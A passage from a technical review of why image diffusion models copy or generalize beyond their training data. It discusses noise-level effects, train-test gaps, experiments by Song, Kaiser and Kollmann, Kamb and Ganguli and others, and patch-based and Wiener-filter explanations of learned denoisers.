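and Dodson and colleagues prove that the remaining difference is at most a constant times $1/(1+\sigma)^2$. A random set of 1,000 pictures has roughly the same mean and main directions of variation as the full 50,000, so the two ideal denoisers nearly agree. As stated, the theorem covers only inputs of bounded length, for which the linear correction to the mean is itself that small. The proof also works for inputs whose length grows in proportion to $\sigma$, as that of noised images does. It does not give the constant, so the noise level at which the agreement begins remains an empirical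 matter.

Like the capture threshold of Wan and colleagues, $r/b$ is higher for isolated pictures. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* reports a similar pattern in the pictures that networks copy. U-Nets trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 more often copied training pictures that were far from their ten nearest neighbours. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first where pictures were densely packed and last where they were sparse. That paper uses "coverage" differently, to mean the share of the data distribution within a fixed distance of a point. In its high-dimensional theory, a region is memorized when the expected number of training examples within that distance is below one.

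### Training less at middle noise

If copying forms at middle noise levels, leaving those levels out of training should reduce it. The network still receives inputs at those levels during sampling, but it has to handle them using what it learned at higher and lower noise levels.

Dodson and colleagues trained EDM on 2,000 CIFAR-10 pictures of cars and skipped every noise level from $\sigma = 1$ to 5. They compared this method with ordinary training and with Yoon and colleagues' earlier remedy, which adds 2,000 pictures of pure noise as a second class. After 40,000 training steps, they generated 1,024 images with each model.

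| Training on 2,000 cars | Copies | FID |
|---|---|---|
| All noise levels | 78.8% | 3.72 |
| Extra class of noise pictures | 9.0% | 2.58 |
| No training from $\sigma = 1$ to 5 | 0.7% | 2.35 |

Skipping the middle range nearly eliminated copying and also gave the best FID. The fall in copying is far too large to be due to chance. The differences in FID are less certain, because 1,024 images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix of 2,048 features well.

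A second experiment used 1,024 greyscale images from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Memorization formed at lower noise levels than in the first experiment, at about $\sigma = 0.55$ to 1.3, or steps 125 to 325 of the model's 1,000-step noise schedule. With ordinary training, 75% of the generated images were copies of training images. Dodson and colleagues tried nine gaps between steps 100 and 350.

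| Steps left out of training | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% |
| 100–200 | 42.9% |
| 100–275 | 13.5% |
| 100–350 | 9.2% |

The widest gap reduced copying the most but worsened the FID from 13.09 to 26.74. This FID is more reliable than the one for cars because it compares 10,000 generated images with 10,000 held-out ones. Some narrower gaps, such as steps 150 to 250, balanced quality and copying better. A gap therefore does not always improve FID the way it did in the car experiment.

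All nine gaps lay in or near the danger zone. Testing a gap of the same width at low or high noise would have shown whether the gap has to be in the middle to reduce copying, or whether any large cut in training does so. The exchange experiments make it more likely that the location matters, since replacing the network at low or high noise had almost no effect.

### How much better does a network denoise its training images?

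Small training sets make copying easy to study, but they leave open what happens in networks trained on ordinary amounts of data. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Diffusion Models Generalize but Not in the Way You Might Think*, an earlier version of *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured the train-test gap of strong image models at each noise level. They noised training and validation pictures, ran the denoiser once, and averaged the squared distance to the clean originals. The relative gap is

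$$G(\sigma) = \frac{E_{\text{val}}(\sigma) - E_{\text{train}}(\sigma)}{E_{\text{train}}(\sigma)}.$$

A gap of 0.5 means that the error is 50% larger on held-out pictures than on training pictures. The held-out pictures serve as a control, which the return experiment by Song and colleagues lacked.

Kaiser and Kollmann tested EDM on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and EDM2 on ImageNet. In every case the gap peaks at intermediate noise, falls sharply on either side, and grows with training time and model size. It is much larger on the two small CIFAR datasets than on ImageNet, even when the networks have similar numbers of parameters. A fixed difference between the training and validation images could produce some gap, but it could not make the gap grow during training.

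The gap between training and validation error can grow even while the network improves on new pictures, if the training error falls faster than the validation error. Kaiser and Kollmann therefore define overfitting more strictly, as validation error rising while training error falls. They found this too, again mainly at intermediate noise, and illustrate it at $\sigma \approx 1.67$, or $t = 0.63$. This is inside the range where Dodson and colleagues found the most one-step copying.

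The gap also depends on how narrowly the labels divide the data. Kaiser and Kollmann sorted the CIFAR-10 pictures into different numbers of classes by visual similarity and retrained EDM with each set of labels. With more classes, the gap grew moderately and its peak moved toward higher noise, but nothing changed at low noise. The threshold $r/b$ suggests that this may be because fewer pictures share each label, so a picture's nearest neighbour under the same label is usually farther away and a single picture still dominates at higher noise. Most of the growth in the gap disappeared when they compared DINOv2 features instead of pixels.

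In another test, on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, EDM2 denoised small patches separately, and the results were then joined. This greatly reduced the gap, so much of the network's advantage on its training pictures seems to come from relations between distant parts of an image.

These gaps also indicate how well the networks fit the empirical score on their training shells. Where a single image dominates, the exact empirical denoiser has almost no error on noised training images but considerable error on held-out ones, so its relative gap is very large. A network with a small gap at low noise denoises its training images only slightly better than new ones. Both errors are tiny in absolute terms, but their ratio is far from the exact denoiser's, so the network has not learned the exact solution, even on the shells. At low noise, these models therefore generate new details partly because they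 underfit inside the supervision region as well as outside it.

### Is a close fit on the shells harmless?

A close fit to the training shells can be harmless at low noise but cause memorization at middle noise. In the exchange experiments at low noise, the small-data network, trained on its own 1,000 pictures, did not turn another network's new images into copies. At middle noise, the same network's shells cover most noised held-out pictures, so a close fit there means returning training images in the middle of a sampling run.

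Kaiser and Kollmann found overfitting that points to a milder harm in networks trained on more data. As the networks fit noised training pictures more closely, they became worse at denoising held-out ones. This is harmful whether the held-out inputs lie on a training shell, where the network has learned the wrong answer for them, or off the shells, where fitting the shells has made its output worse. But a network can have a train-test gap without copying. EDM has a clear gap on CIFAR-10 even when trained on all 50,000 pictures, yet it does not copy them.

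Kaiser and Kollmann also looked for signs of overfitting in finished samples. They compared generated images with training and validation images, using the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features instead of FID's Inception features. On ImageNet, the relative gap between the two distances levelled off or even shrank with longer training, while the gap in one-step denoising kept growing. They then stopped sampling runs at noise levels from $\sigma = 2.2$ to 0.6 and denoised the intermediate states in one step. The result was the same as for finished samples, so the remaining steps of a full run were not the cause. They concluded that sampling runs avoid the inputs on which the networks overfit.

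The comparison does not justify so strong a conclusion. In the denoising test, each training input is a noised version of a picture the network was trained on and may partly recognize. A sampling state has no original to recognize, so a model that rarely copies would show a small gap for that reason alone. The Fréchet distance is also a coarse measure here. For ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, one random set of training pictures is 13.5 from another and 20.6 from the validation set, while the generated images are more than 52 from the training pictures. Wholesale copying would be obvious on this scale, but a slight bias toward training pictures, like the one Kaiser and Kollmann later found by comparing individual images, could go unnoticed.

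Low noise is not always safe either. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026) trained U-Nets with between 29,000 and 240 million parameters on 512 to 8,192 grey CelebA pictures. Training ran for up to two million steps, with a fixed set of noise draws for each picture. At a fixed noise level, the test loss first fell as the networks grew, then rose to a peak, then settled above its earlier minimum. It settled higher at lower noise levels, which seems to contradict a danger zone at intermediate noise levels.

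Part of the difference comes from the choice of loss. Urfin and colleagues measure the error in predicting the noise, which equals the denoiser's squared error divided by $\sigma^2$. An average squared error of 0.01 per pixel counts as 0.01 at $\sigma = 1$ but as 1 at $\sigma = 0.1$. The rest comes from how far the training went. Urfin and colleagues found that the largest networks move toward the empirical score when trained without regularization, and the exact denoiser copies most reliably at low noise. Stopping training early removed both the peak and the high plateau, and the best results then came from large networks.

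## Does narrow training coverage cause generalization?

A network trained only on thin shells has no training target for most of the inputs it receives during sampling, but it must still produce an output. Song and colleagues argue that this is why diffusion models generate new images. Their idea, which they call "freedom of extrapolation", is that the less of the input space the training covers, the more the network can depart from the empirical score. If they are right, training on the same target over more of the input space should turn a model that generates new images into one that copies its training images.

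### The same target in more places

In ordinary training, a single set of images determines the empirical score and also supplies the inputs at which the network learns it. Song and colleagues split these roles between two sets. A *score set* of 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 100 from each class, determines the target $s_\star$. A *region set*, which contains the score set and further pictures from the same classes, supplies the inputs. They kept the score set fixed, enlarged the region set up to the whole of ImageNet, and trained networks to minimize

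$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\epsilon}\left\|s_\theta(z_t,t) - s_\star(z_t,t)\right\|^2, \qquad z_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t\epsilon,$$

with $x$ drawn from the region set.

The usual training target, $-\epsilon/\sigma_t$, doesn't work here because it points back to $x$, which may not belong to the score set. Computing $s_\star$ exactly means averaging over 100,000 images for every input. So they replace the average with one random draw:

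1. Pick $x$ from the region set and add noise to get $z_t$.
2. Compute the posterior weights of the images in the score set, as if one of them had produced $z_t$.
3. Draw one image $y$ from the score set according to these weights.
4. Train the network's output at $z_t$ toward $(\alpha_t y - z_t)/\sigma_t^2$, the arrow that points to $y$.

The average of this arrow over the draws of $y$ is $s_\star$, so, as in ordinary training, the loss is the squared distance to $s_\star$ plus a constant, and the random target gives the same minimizer as the exact one. If the two sets are identical, the procedure is equivalent to ordinary training, because the true source of a noisy input is already a draw from the posterior weights. Song and colleagues call the method importance sampling and use Faiss, a library for nearest-neighbour search, to speed up the draws.

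The experiment used SiT-L and UNet-B (a U-Net with attention layers). Each trained model generated 256 images, and the calibrated distance from these images to the score set was computed. When the region set and score set were identical, both architectures generated new images. The share of copies rose as the region set grew, and both architectures memorized when it was much larger than the score set.

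This is good evidence against lack of capacity as an explanation of novelty, because both networks can learn to copy from a set of 100,000 images that they don't copy after ordinary training. Changing the size of the region set changes only the noisy inputs, not how often each image in the score set serves as a target. On the default schedule of about 100 million noisy inputs, each image is the target about 1,000 times on average.

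### Size or location?

Song and colleagues attribute the result to the region's size. But a larger region set also adds noised photographs that are not in the score set, and the target for each of these inputs points to a different photograph.

Suppose the two nearest images in the score set are 60 and 62 away from the new photograph and 80 away from each other. At $t = 0.5$, the log ratio of their posterior weights has mean $(62^2 - 60^2)/2 = 122$ and standard deviation 80. In about 99% of noise draws, one image has over 95% of their combined weight, and that image is the nearer one about 94% of the time. The network therefore learns to turn a noisy picture of one dog into a specific picture of another. When the region set is all of ImageNet, more than 90% of training inputs are of this kind.

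These inputs also lie near sampling paths, although Kaiser and Kollmann found that a network responds somewhat differently to sampling states than to noised photographs. A sampling run that drifts off the shells of the score set now enters a region where the network has learned to steer it back to that set. The experiment therefore trains the network almost directly to copy, at the inputs where copying most affects the generated images.

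Comparing it with ordinary training shows that size alone can't be the cause.

| Images that determine the target | Images that supply the inputs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from CIFAR-10 | The same 1,000 | 92% copies |
| 100,000 from ImageNet | The same 100,000 | New |
| 100,000 from ImageNet | Up to all 1.28 million | Increasingly copies |
| All 1.28 million from ImageNet | The same 1.28 million | New |

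At the widest setting of the experiment, the inputs are the same as in ordinary ImageNet training, but the targets differ, so the results are opposite. Song and colleagues' claim is about a fixed target, so this result does not contradict it. But the result does mean that one can't predict copying from the size of the supervision region.

The CIFAR-10 model has the smallest region in the table but still copies training images. This is probably because, at middle noise, its few shells already cover most noised held-out pictures, as Dodson and colleagues found, while a single image dominates the target. If so, the small training set and the enlarged region set both lead to copying because the network learns to return one particular training image at inputs that sampling runs visit.

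Song and colleagues do not report two controls that would help separate the effect of the region set's size from that of its location. The first would add the same number of shells around pictures that no sampling run approaches, such as photographs with shuffled pixels, while keeping the target fixed. If size matters, this should also cause copying. The second would enlarge the region set only within a chosen range of noise levels. Enlarging it at high noise should have little effect, because noised photographs already fall on the score set's shells at those levels.

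They also argue that the view they call global underfitting can't explain their result. But one would expect a network to fit a target better where it has training data, whether or not one divides the input space into regions. The experiment shows that the missing targets matter for novelty, but not why the network's output where those targets are missing produces good images instead of noise.

### Do random training targets produce new images?

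The usual training target is random, because each training step uses only one of the images that could have produced the noisy input. Vastola (2025) argues in *Generalization Through Variance* that diffusion models generalize largely because of this randomness.

The randomness is greatest between training examples. For two examples at $+1$ and $-1$, in the unshrunken notation, the variance of the target at input $x$ is

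$$\frac{1 - \tanh^2(x/\sigma^2)}{\sigma^4}.$$

At $\sigma = 0.5$ this is 16 at the midpoint but about 0.02 at $x = 1$. A network trained on a finite number of such targets makes larger errors near the midpoint, which can leave some samples in the gap.

Vastola imagines training many models on different random draws of noisy inputs and averaging the distributions they generate. If the learned scores vary in a roughly Gaussian way, one can sample from this average by following the mean learned score and adding a random force whose covariance depends on how much the scores vary between models. When the mean learned score equals the empirical score, only the random force keeps samples from ending on training examples, so the models generalize if and only if this force is nonzero.

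For a linear model with $F$ fixed features trained on $P$ noisy inputs, the covariance of the force is proportional to $F/P$ when both are large, so it vanishes if $P$ grows while $F$ stays fixed. Vastola derives a similar result for "lazy" neural networks, which are so wide that their weights hardly change during training. In an example with training points at $-1$, 0 and 1, linear models put more probability between the points as $F/P$ rises from 1/4 to 4. In a second example, the training points are the corners of a square, and the models fill in either its sides or a cross through the middle, depending on their features and the square's orientation.

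Image models are probably far from this range. Vastola cites a strong CIFAR-10 model with 56 million parameters and 200 million training samples. A linear model with 56 million weights would have about 18,000 weights for each of an image's 3,072 colour values, so $F/P$ would be about 0.0001. The comparison is rough because deep networks are not linear, but the random force would have to be much more effective in deep networks to matter as much.

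Bertrand and colleagues object that the targets for images are hardly random. They measured the cosine similarity between the usual random target and the exact one for 256 noised training examples at each of several noise levels. On two-moons, a two-dimensional data set shaped like two crescents, the two targets differ in direction over much of the schedule. On CIFAR-10, they are almost identical by $t = 0.8$ and stay so down to $t = 0$. Both data sets have 50,000 examples, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference. In a repeat of the measurement on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the targets aligned sooner at higher resolutions.

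*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) proves that for lazy high-dimensional models, the remaining randomness in the target is exponentially small in the dimension. This is the same concentration of the posterior weights. Vastola uses lazy networks, among other cases, to support the opposite view.

Bertrand and colleagues also trained networks on less random targets. They averaged over $M$ images, the true source and $M-1$ random others. They weighted each image by the exact posterior probability that it was the source, given the group, so the averaging reduces the variance of the targets without changing the minimizer. With $M$ at 128, 256 and 1,000, FID on CIFAR-10 and CelebA did not get worse, and it improved slightly as $M$ grew. This held with both Inception and DINOv2 features, and against both training and test images.

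That result is weaker than it looks, because a stable FID doesn't show that the images stayed new. The averaging also leaves much of the randomness near the collapse time. If 100 of the 50,000 images share the weight equally, a random group of 999 contains only about two of them, and about 43% of the target's variance remains.

Their switching experiment is better evidence because it measured distance to the training set and showed no loss of novelty when the sampler followed the exact field down to $t = 0.8$. On CIFAR-10, nearly all the randomness in the targets is above that level, so novelty does not require the network's errors there. However, the network uses the same weights at all noise levels, so random targets at high noise could still affect its output at low noise.

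The experiment with two image sets also counts against the random-target explanation. A noised photograph from outside the score set lies between training images more often than a noised training image does, so its target is more random. Under Vastola's account, enlarging the region set should therefore fill in more of the gaps between training images, but it led to more copying. Random targets can produce new samples in low dimensions, but they are unlikely to be the main reason image models produce them.

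### Changing the target at high noise

*Ambient diffusion* changes the training objective. The version in *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) uses a chosen noise level $\tau$ to make one noisy copy $y_i = x_i + \tau\eta_i$ of each training image before training starts. At noise levels below $\tau$, training is as usual. Above $\tau$, the network receives only noisier versions of $y_i$ and never has the clean image as a target.

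Let $x$ be such an input at noise level $\sigma$, and $h(x,\sigma)$ the network's guess at the clean image. A fraction $\tau^2/\sigma^2$ of the total noise variance was already in $y_i$, so the corresponding guess at $y_i$ keeps that fraction of the displacement from $h$ to $x$. The loss compares this guess with the noisy copy:

$$\left\|\left(1-\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\right)h(x,\sigma) + \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2}\,x - y_i\right\|^2 .$$

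With unlimited images, minimizing this loss gives the population denoiser. Shah and colleagues prove that when the training set is finite, a sampler using the exact minimizer reaches one of the noisy copies $y_i$ at level $\tau$, not a clean training image. Making only one noisy copy of each image matters because averaging $m$ independent copies would reduce the noise to $\tau/\sqrt{m}$, revealing the original as $m$ grows.

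In tests on 300 face photographs from FFHQ, values of $\tau$ from 0.4 to 4 gave different balances between FID and copying, and some improved on ordinary training in both respects. Much lower or higher values gave results like those of ordinary training, which makes sense because a very small $\tau$ leaves the copies almost clean and a very large one leaves almost the whole schedule unchanged. The useful values fall within the range where Dodson and colleagues found that swapping networks determines whether a CIFAR-10 run ends in a copy, though the two data sets may not be directly comparable.

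Song and colleagues cite ambient diffusion as a case where the minimizer differs from the empirical score and a model can generalize without selective underfitting. The minimizer does differ above $\tau$, but a model that minimized both parts of the loss exactly would still produce only copies of training images. Sampling would reach a noisy copy $y_i$ of a training image $x_i$ at level $\tau$, then follow the ordinary empirical score, which leads from almost every starting point to a training image. If one image dominates the posterior at $\tau$, the final image would nearly always be $x_i$.

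The method must therefore work because trained networks don't reach the exact solution. Shah and colleagues suggest that noisy copies are harder to memorize because noise cannot be compressed. They only conjecture that using an ambient model at high noise and an ordinary one at low noise avoids copying the training data if the learned functions are smooth. The method also narrows training coverage. Inputs made from $y_i$ lie on the usual shell around $x_i$, but only near one fixed direction. So we can't tell from the method's success whether the different target or the narrower coverage matters more.

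They also give a reason to avoid memorization specifically at high noise. A training set may contain only one example of a rare kind of picture, and memorizing it may be the only way to represent that kind well. Strong noise makes rare and common kinds hard to tell apart, so memorizing the example helps little there, though at low noise it can still provide realistic detail.

### Is selective underfitting a form of benign overfitting?

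Song and colleagues draw an analogy to benign overfitting, in which training selects a good function from the many that fit a classifier's labels exactly. In their analogy, a diffusion model fits the empirical score on the shells, and training selects a good extension beyond the shells from the many possible ones. They call the analogy structural, not literal.

The literal version conflicts with the training objective. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that the population score does not minimize the training loss on a finite data set. Farghly and colleagues start from a lemma about the same gap. For any fixed function, its expected squared error on noised training images plus its expected squared error on noised population draws is at least

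$$\frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left\|s_\star - s_{\text{pop}}\right\|^2,$$

where the average runs over training sets and their noised images. A function can't be close to two distant targets at the same input. And since the training images come from the population, one can calculate both errors on the same inputs once one averages over all possible training sets.

That last step requires a function chosen before the training set is drawn, so it doesn't apply to a trained network. A function that depends on the training images can avoid the bound by switching between the two scores. The score of a source that rarely returns a training image does this.

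Their main theorem, with its strict threshold of $1/32$ for both errors, does cover trained networks. Its bound on the number of training images, for the standard unweighted loss and a sufficiently low noise cut-off, is

$$N \ge \left(8\sigma_{\min}\sqrt{d}\right)^{-d'/2},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the lowest noise level in the loss and $d'$ is the intrinsic dimension of the data. For $d = 4096$ and $\sigma_{\min} = 0.001$, this gives about 800 images if $d' = 20$ and about $3\times10^{14}$ if $d' = 100$. Above $\sigma_{\min} = 0.002$, the right-hand side is below one and the bound excludes nothing. The theorem therefore has force only for complex data and very low noise.

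Whether training finds a function that fits the shells closely and behaves well elsewhere is a separate matter, and here a linear model shows how diffusion differs from ordinary regression. If there are fewer training images than dimensions, the images do not vary at all in some directions. In such a direction, noised training inputs have variance $\sigma^2$, all of it from the noise, so the best linear score is $-x/\sigma^2$. If the population has variance 1 there, the correct score is $-x/(1+\sigma^2)$. The mean squared error on new noised examples is

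$$\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}-\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\right)^2(1+\sigma^2) = \frac{1}{\sigma^4(1+\sigma^2)},$$

or about 9,900 at $\sigma = 0.1$, which is 10,000 times the mean square of the correct score.

In regression without added noise, the training inputs have no component in those directions, so many linear functions fit the data, and the usual preference for small weights selects a harmless one. In score matching, the noise supplies inputs in every direction, so the fit is unique and wrong. Farghly and colleagues conclude that score matching lacks the mechanism behind benign overfitting. In the analogy by Song and colleagues, freedom outside the shells therefore also depends on the model, because a linear function fitted on the shells is fixed everywhere else.

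Using one network for all noise levels can reduce overfitting. Farghly and colleagues show that a linear score shared across noise levels acts like one with a penalty on large weights. They also trained U-Nets that receive no information about the noise level on a range of levels, then measured the error at the lowest one. As the range widened, the training error at that level rose, while the test error first fell and then rose. So a network's output at a given input can depend on its training at other noise levels as well as on nearby shells.

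Urfin and colleagues found a form of benign overfitting in diffusion models, but it leads to memorization. They fixed $m$ noise draws for each of $n$ training images and calculated the losses for networks with $p$ random features and a trained output layer. A network needs about $nm$ features to fit all the noisy inputs exactly. The test loss peaks at that point and then falls as $p$ grows, which is the double descent known from classifiers.

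Beyond the peak, the networks also handle fresh noise on the training images well, so they do generalize to new noise draws. But the empirical score is the function that is correct for every noise draw on the training images, so fitting more smoothly between the noisy inputs brings the network closer to copying. With $m = 1$, the test loss after the peak falls below its earlier minimum, as in benign overfitting. Overfitting starts to do harm at $m = 2$, and Urfin and colleagues estimate that standard image models see each picture with about 2,000 noise draws.

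This also explains an apparent contradiction with Farghly and colleagues, who report no double descent. Their theory averages over all possible noise, which corresponds to infinite $m$. The peak would then require an infinitely large network, so only the initial fall and the later rise remain. The rise begins when $p$ is about $n$, regardless of $m$.

These results refute a literal analogy with benign overfitting, but a structural similarity remains. The exchange experiments at low noise suggest that a network can fit the training shells closely and still behave well elsewhere. However, the explanation for why benign overfitting is useful in classifiers doesn't carry over. Training a classifier to completion tends to select a good function without further help, while training a large diffusion model to completion leads it toward the empirical score.

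## What shapes the learned score away from the training data?

At low noise, infinitely many functions fit the empirical score on the training shells, and with most of them a sampler outside those shells would produce static. Yet networks with quite different architectures, trained on the same images, generate similar images from the same starting noise. Something besides the training loss must therefore influence which function a network learns.

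Researchers have proposed explicit formulas for the function a network learns. To test a formula, they use it and a trained network to generate images from the same starting noise, then compare the results. The usual measure is $r^2$, which is 1 when the two images are identical.

### Denoising patch by patch

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Each output pixel therefore depends mostly on nearby input pixels (*locality*), and shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount (*translation equivariance*). *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives the best possible denoiser with these two properties.

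Suppose the output at pixel $q$ may depend only on a patch $\Omega_q$ around that pixel. The squared error is then smallest if one computes the exact denoiser's weighted average of training images from the patch alone:

$$D_q(x,\sigma) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i^q\, x_{i,q}, \qquad w_i^q = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\|x_{\Omega_q} - x_{i,\Omega_q}\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j \exp\!\left(-\|x_{\Omega_q} - x_{j,\Omega_q}\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)} .$$

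Here $x_{i,q}$ is the value of training image $i$ at pixel $q$, and the subscript $\Omega_q$ restricts an image to the patch. This denoiser differs from the exact one only in measuring distances over a patch instead of the whole image. Each pixel therefore has its own weights, so one corner of a picture can move toward one training image while the opposite corner moves toward another.

If the denoiser is also equivariant, it can't use the patch's position, so it compares the patch with training patches from every position. On CIFAR-10, this raises the number of candidates per pixel from 50,000 to about 51 million. An equivariant denoiser without locality would produce only shifted copies of training images.

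Kamb and Ganguli prove that if a sampling path converges, the finished image is a mosaic in which each pixel has the centre value of the training patch closest to the pixel's surroundings. Their simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. Every pixel of a finished image is then black or white and matches the majority colour of the patch around it. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick satisfy this condition. On a canvas of 32 by 32 pixels whose opposite edges join, there are about 4.9 million such images, and stripes are only one family of solutions.

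The theory does not predict the patch size, so Kamb and Ganguli measured it in trained networks, where it shrinks during sampling to less than about 5 pixels. They set one patch width per noise level to match. They then compared the formula with two kinds of convolutional network, U-Nets and simpler ResNets. The table gives the median $r^2$.

| Data | ResNet | U-Net |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
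| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA, 32 by 32 pixels | 0.96 | 0.90 (formula without equivariance) |

CelebA may be an exception because eyes and mouths are always in about the same place in its pictures, and a U-Net can learn to treat positions differently. It can do so because its output at one pixel can depend on the whole image, including its border, whereas the ResNet's output depends on at most 17 by 17 pixels.

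The formula also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in sampling, parts of the image more than a few pixels apart develop independently, so nothing ensures that the trousers end up with two legs.

None of these networks has attention layers, which let distant parts of an image influence each other directly. For a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the formula predicts the network's outputs with a median $r^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact denoiser. In many cases, the network produces a coherent object where the formula produces a patchwork with a similar layout.

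### Why training might favour local denoising

Niedoba and colleagues measured how strongly a CIFAR-10 network's output at one pixel responds to each input pixel, and found that the response is concentrated near that pixel. Half of the total response comes from a square of 13 by 13 pixels at $\sigma = 30$, and from a square of 3 by 3 at $\sigma = 0.03$. The training objective doesn't require this locality, since the exact denoiser depends on every pixel.

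Their explanation fits well with the picture of training shells. At low noise, a noised training image is closest to its own source, and each of its patches is closest to the matching patch in that source or to one that looks nearly the same. Comparing patches therefore gives almost the same output as comparing whole images. At very high noise, both methods return roughly the average of the training set. So at these noise levels, a patch denoiser and the exact denoiser have nearly the same training loss.

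Off the shells, the exact denoiser turns a slightly noisy new photograph into the nearest training image, while the patch denoiser finds a good match for each small piece and so preserves the photograph. The patch denoiser is an example of a function that nearly fits the empirical score on the shells at low noise but departs from it elsewhere.

At middle noise levels, patch denoisers differ from the exact denoiser even on noised training images, much as trained networks do. Locality would therefore explain why trained networks deviate from the exact denoiser inside the supervision region as well as outside it. Selective underfitting alone does not explain the deviation inside the region.

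They also built a patch-based sampler that needs no training. It denoises many overlapping patches with the exact formula and averages the results where they overlap. Its CIFAR-10 images had an average similarity of 0.55 to those of trained networks, measured with SSCD, a set of features for detecting copies. The exact denoiser and a Gaussian denoiser both scored 0.34. The patch sampler's images resemble the networks' in colour and layout but have visible artifacts, because small errors from the middle of the run accumulate.

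### Locality from the images themselves

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that local behaviour comes from the training images and not from convolution. They start from the best *linear* denoiser, the Wiener filter. This is the linear function that the ideal denoiser approaches at high noise, but here one uses it at every noise level. Along a principal direction in which the data have variance $\lambda$, it multiplies the input's deviation from the mean by

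$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \sigma^2}.$$

At $\sigma = 1$, the filter keeps 99% of the deviation in a direction with variance 100 and 1% in a direction with variance 0.01. In photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so the directions with high variance are broad, smooth patterns. The covariance matrix alone therefore makes the filter average each pixel with its neighbours, over a distance that shrinks as the noise falls.

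Lukoianov and colleagues found that a diffusion transformer, whose attention layers span the whole image, develops nearly the same pattern of sensitivity on CIFAR-10 as a U-Net. Both patterns resemble the filter's. On CelebA-HQ, where every face is centred, the pattern changes from pixel to pixel and follows correlations between distant pixels, such as those across the two eyes.

In their most direct test, the researchers added a letter W in a random colour to every CIFAR-10 picture, so that the pixels of the W varied together, and trained a new U-Net. A W then appeared in the network's sensitivity pattern when the noise was weak compared with the added colour. So a convolutional network can learn long-range dependence if the data contain it. Architecture still matters, since a ResNet with a receptive field of 17 by 17 pixels could not learn a larger W in a single denoising step.

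They then replaced Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with the set of pixels to which the Wiener filter gives appreciable weight. This removes the need to measure patch sizes in a trained network. The table shows the average $r^2$ of several formulas against the same kind of U-Net without attention. The last row compares two networks that differ only in their random initial weights.

| Formula | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
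|---|---|---|---|
| Exact denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Niedoba and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| A second network | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Kamb and Ganguli's formula scores 0.30 on CIFAR-10 in the table but 0.90 in their own tests. The networks and the fitted patch sizes differ, and one group reports averages while the other reports medians. The two $r^2$ values may also be different quantities, since the one in the table can be negative and a squared correlation can't. Readers can compare formulas within the table, but a high score from one paper doesn't refute a low score from another.

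All the formulas leave a lot unexplained on MNIST. The best reaches 0.49, although two networks agree at 0.97.

### How far does a Gaussian description go?

The Wiener filter is also the exact denoiser for Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the training set. It can't copy a training picture because it depends only on that mean and covariance, which are nearly the same for any large random sample of pictures. A sampler that uses this filter draws from that Gaussian.

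Lukoianov and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and Vastola and by Li, Dai and Qu, who found that trained denoisers come close to this Gaussian denoiser. The match is closest at high noise and in models that generalize. But the empirical denoiser is also nearly linear at high noise, so agreement there is little evidence of how a network extrapolates.

Comparing finished images is more informative. The Wiener filter's images are closer to the network's than the exact denoiser's are on all three data sets in the table, and on CelebA-HQ the filter reaches 0.82. Lukoianov and colleagues write that the filter outperforms all the earlier formulas based on the exact denoiser. On CIFAR-10, this is true for mean squared error (0.032, against 0.049 for the patch sampler of Niedoba and colleagues) but not for $r^2$.

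Pixel measures also favour the filter because they depend heavily on overall colour and layout, which a covariance matrix captures well. Gaussian samples are as smooth as photographs but contain no distinct objects. Niedoba and colleagues compared images using SSCD features and found that the Gaussian denoiser's images were no more similar to the networks' than the exact denoiser's were. When they compared single denoising steps, a patch-based denoiser generally matched the network better than the Gaussian formula did for $\sigma$ between 0.3 and 3. Near-linear structure therefore seems to account for much of an image's broad layout but little of its recognizable content.

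### Bases that adapt to the image

A Wiener filter uses the same principal directions for every input. Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues had already proposed in 2023, in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, that trained networks use directions that depend on the picture. Near any given input, a network can be approximated by a linear function, whose principal directions are the patterns the network keeps or removes. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found wave-like patterns that run along the picture's contours and fill its uniform areas. Such a denoiser can keep an edge sharp where a fixed filter would blur it.

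The same paper reports an often-cited experiment in which two networks were trained on separate sets of photographs with no picture in common. With enough photographs, the networks converged to nearly the same function and produced nearly identical images from the same noise. Networks that copied their own training sets could not agree this way, so the result is strong evidence of generalization.

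The agreement between the two networks doesn't identify the cause, though. Two Wiener filters computed from separate large samples would also agree, as would two patch denoisers with enough data. Agreement also doesn't show that the shared function is correct, because both networks could have the same bias. Niedoba and colleagues add that the 2023 paper doesn't examine how trained networks deviate from the empirical denoiser.

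### When does a patch denoiser memorize?

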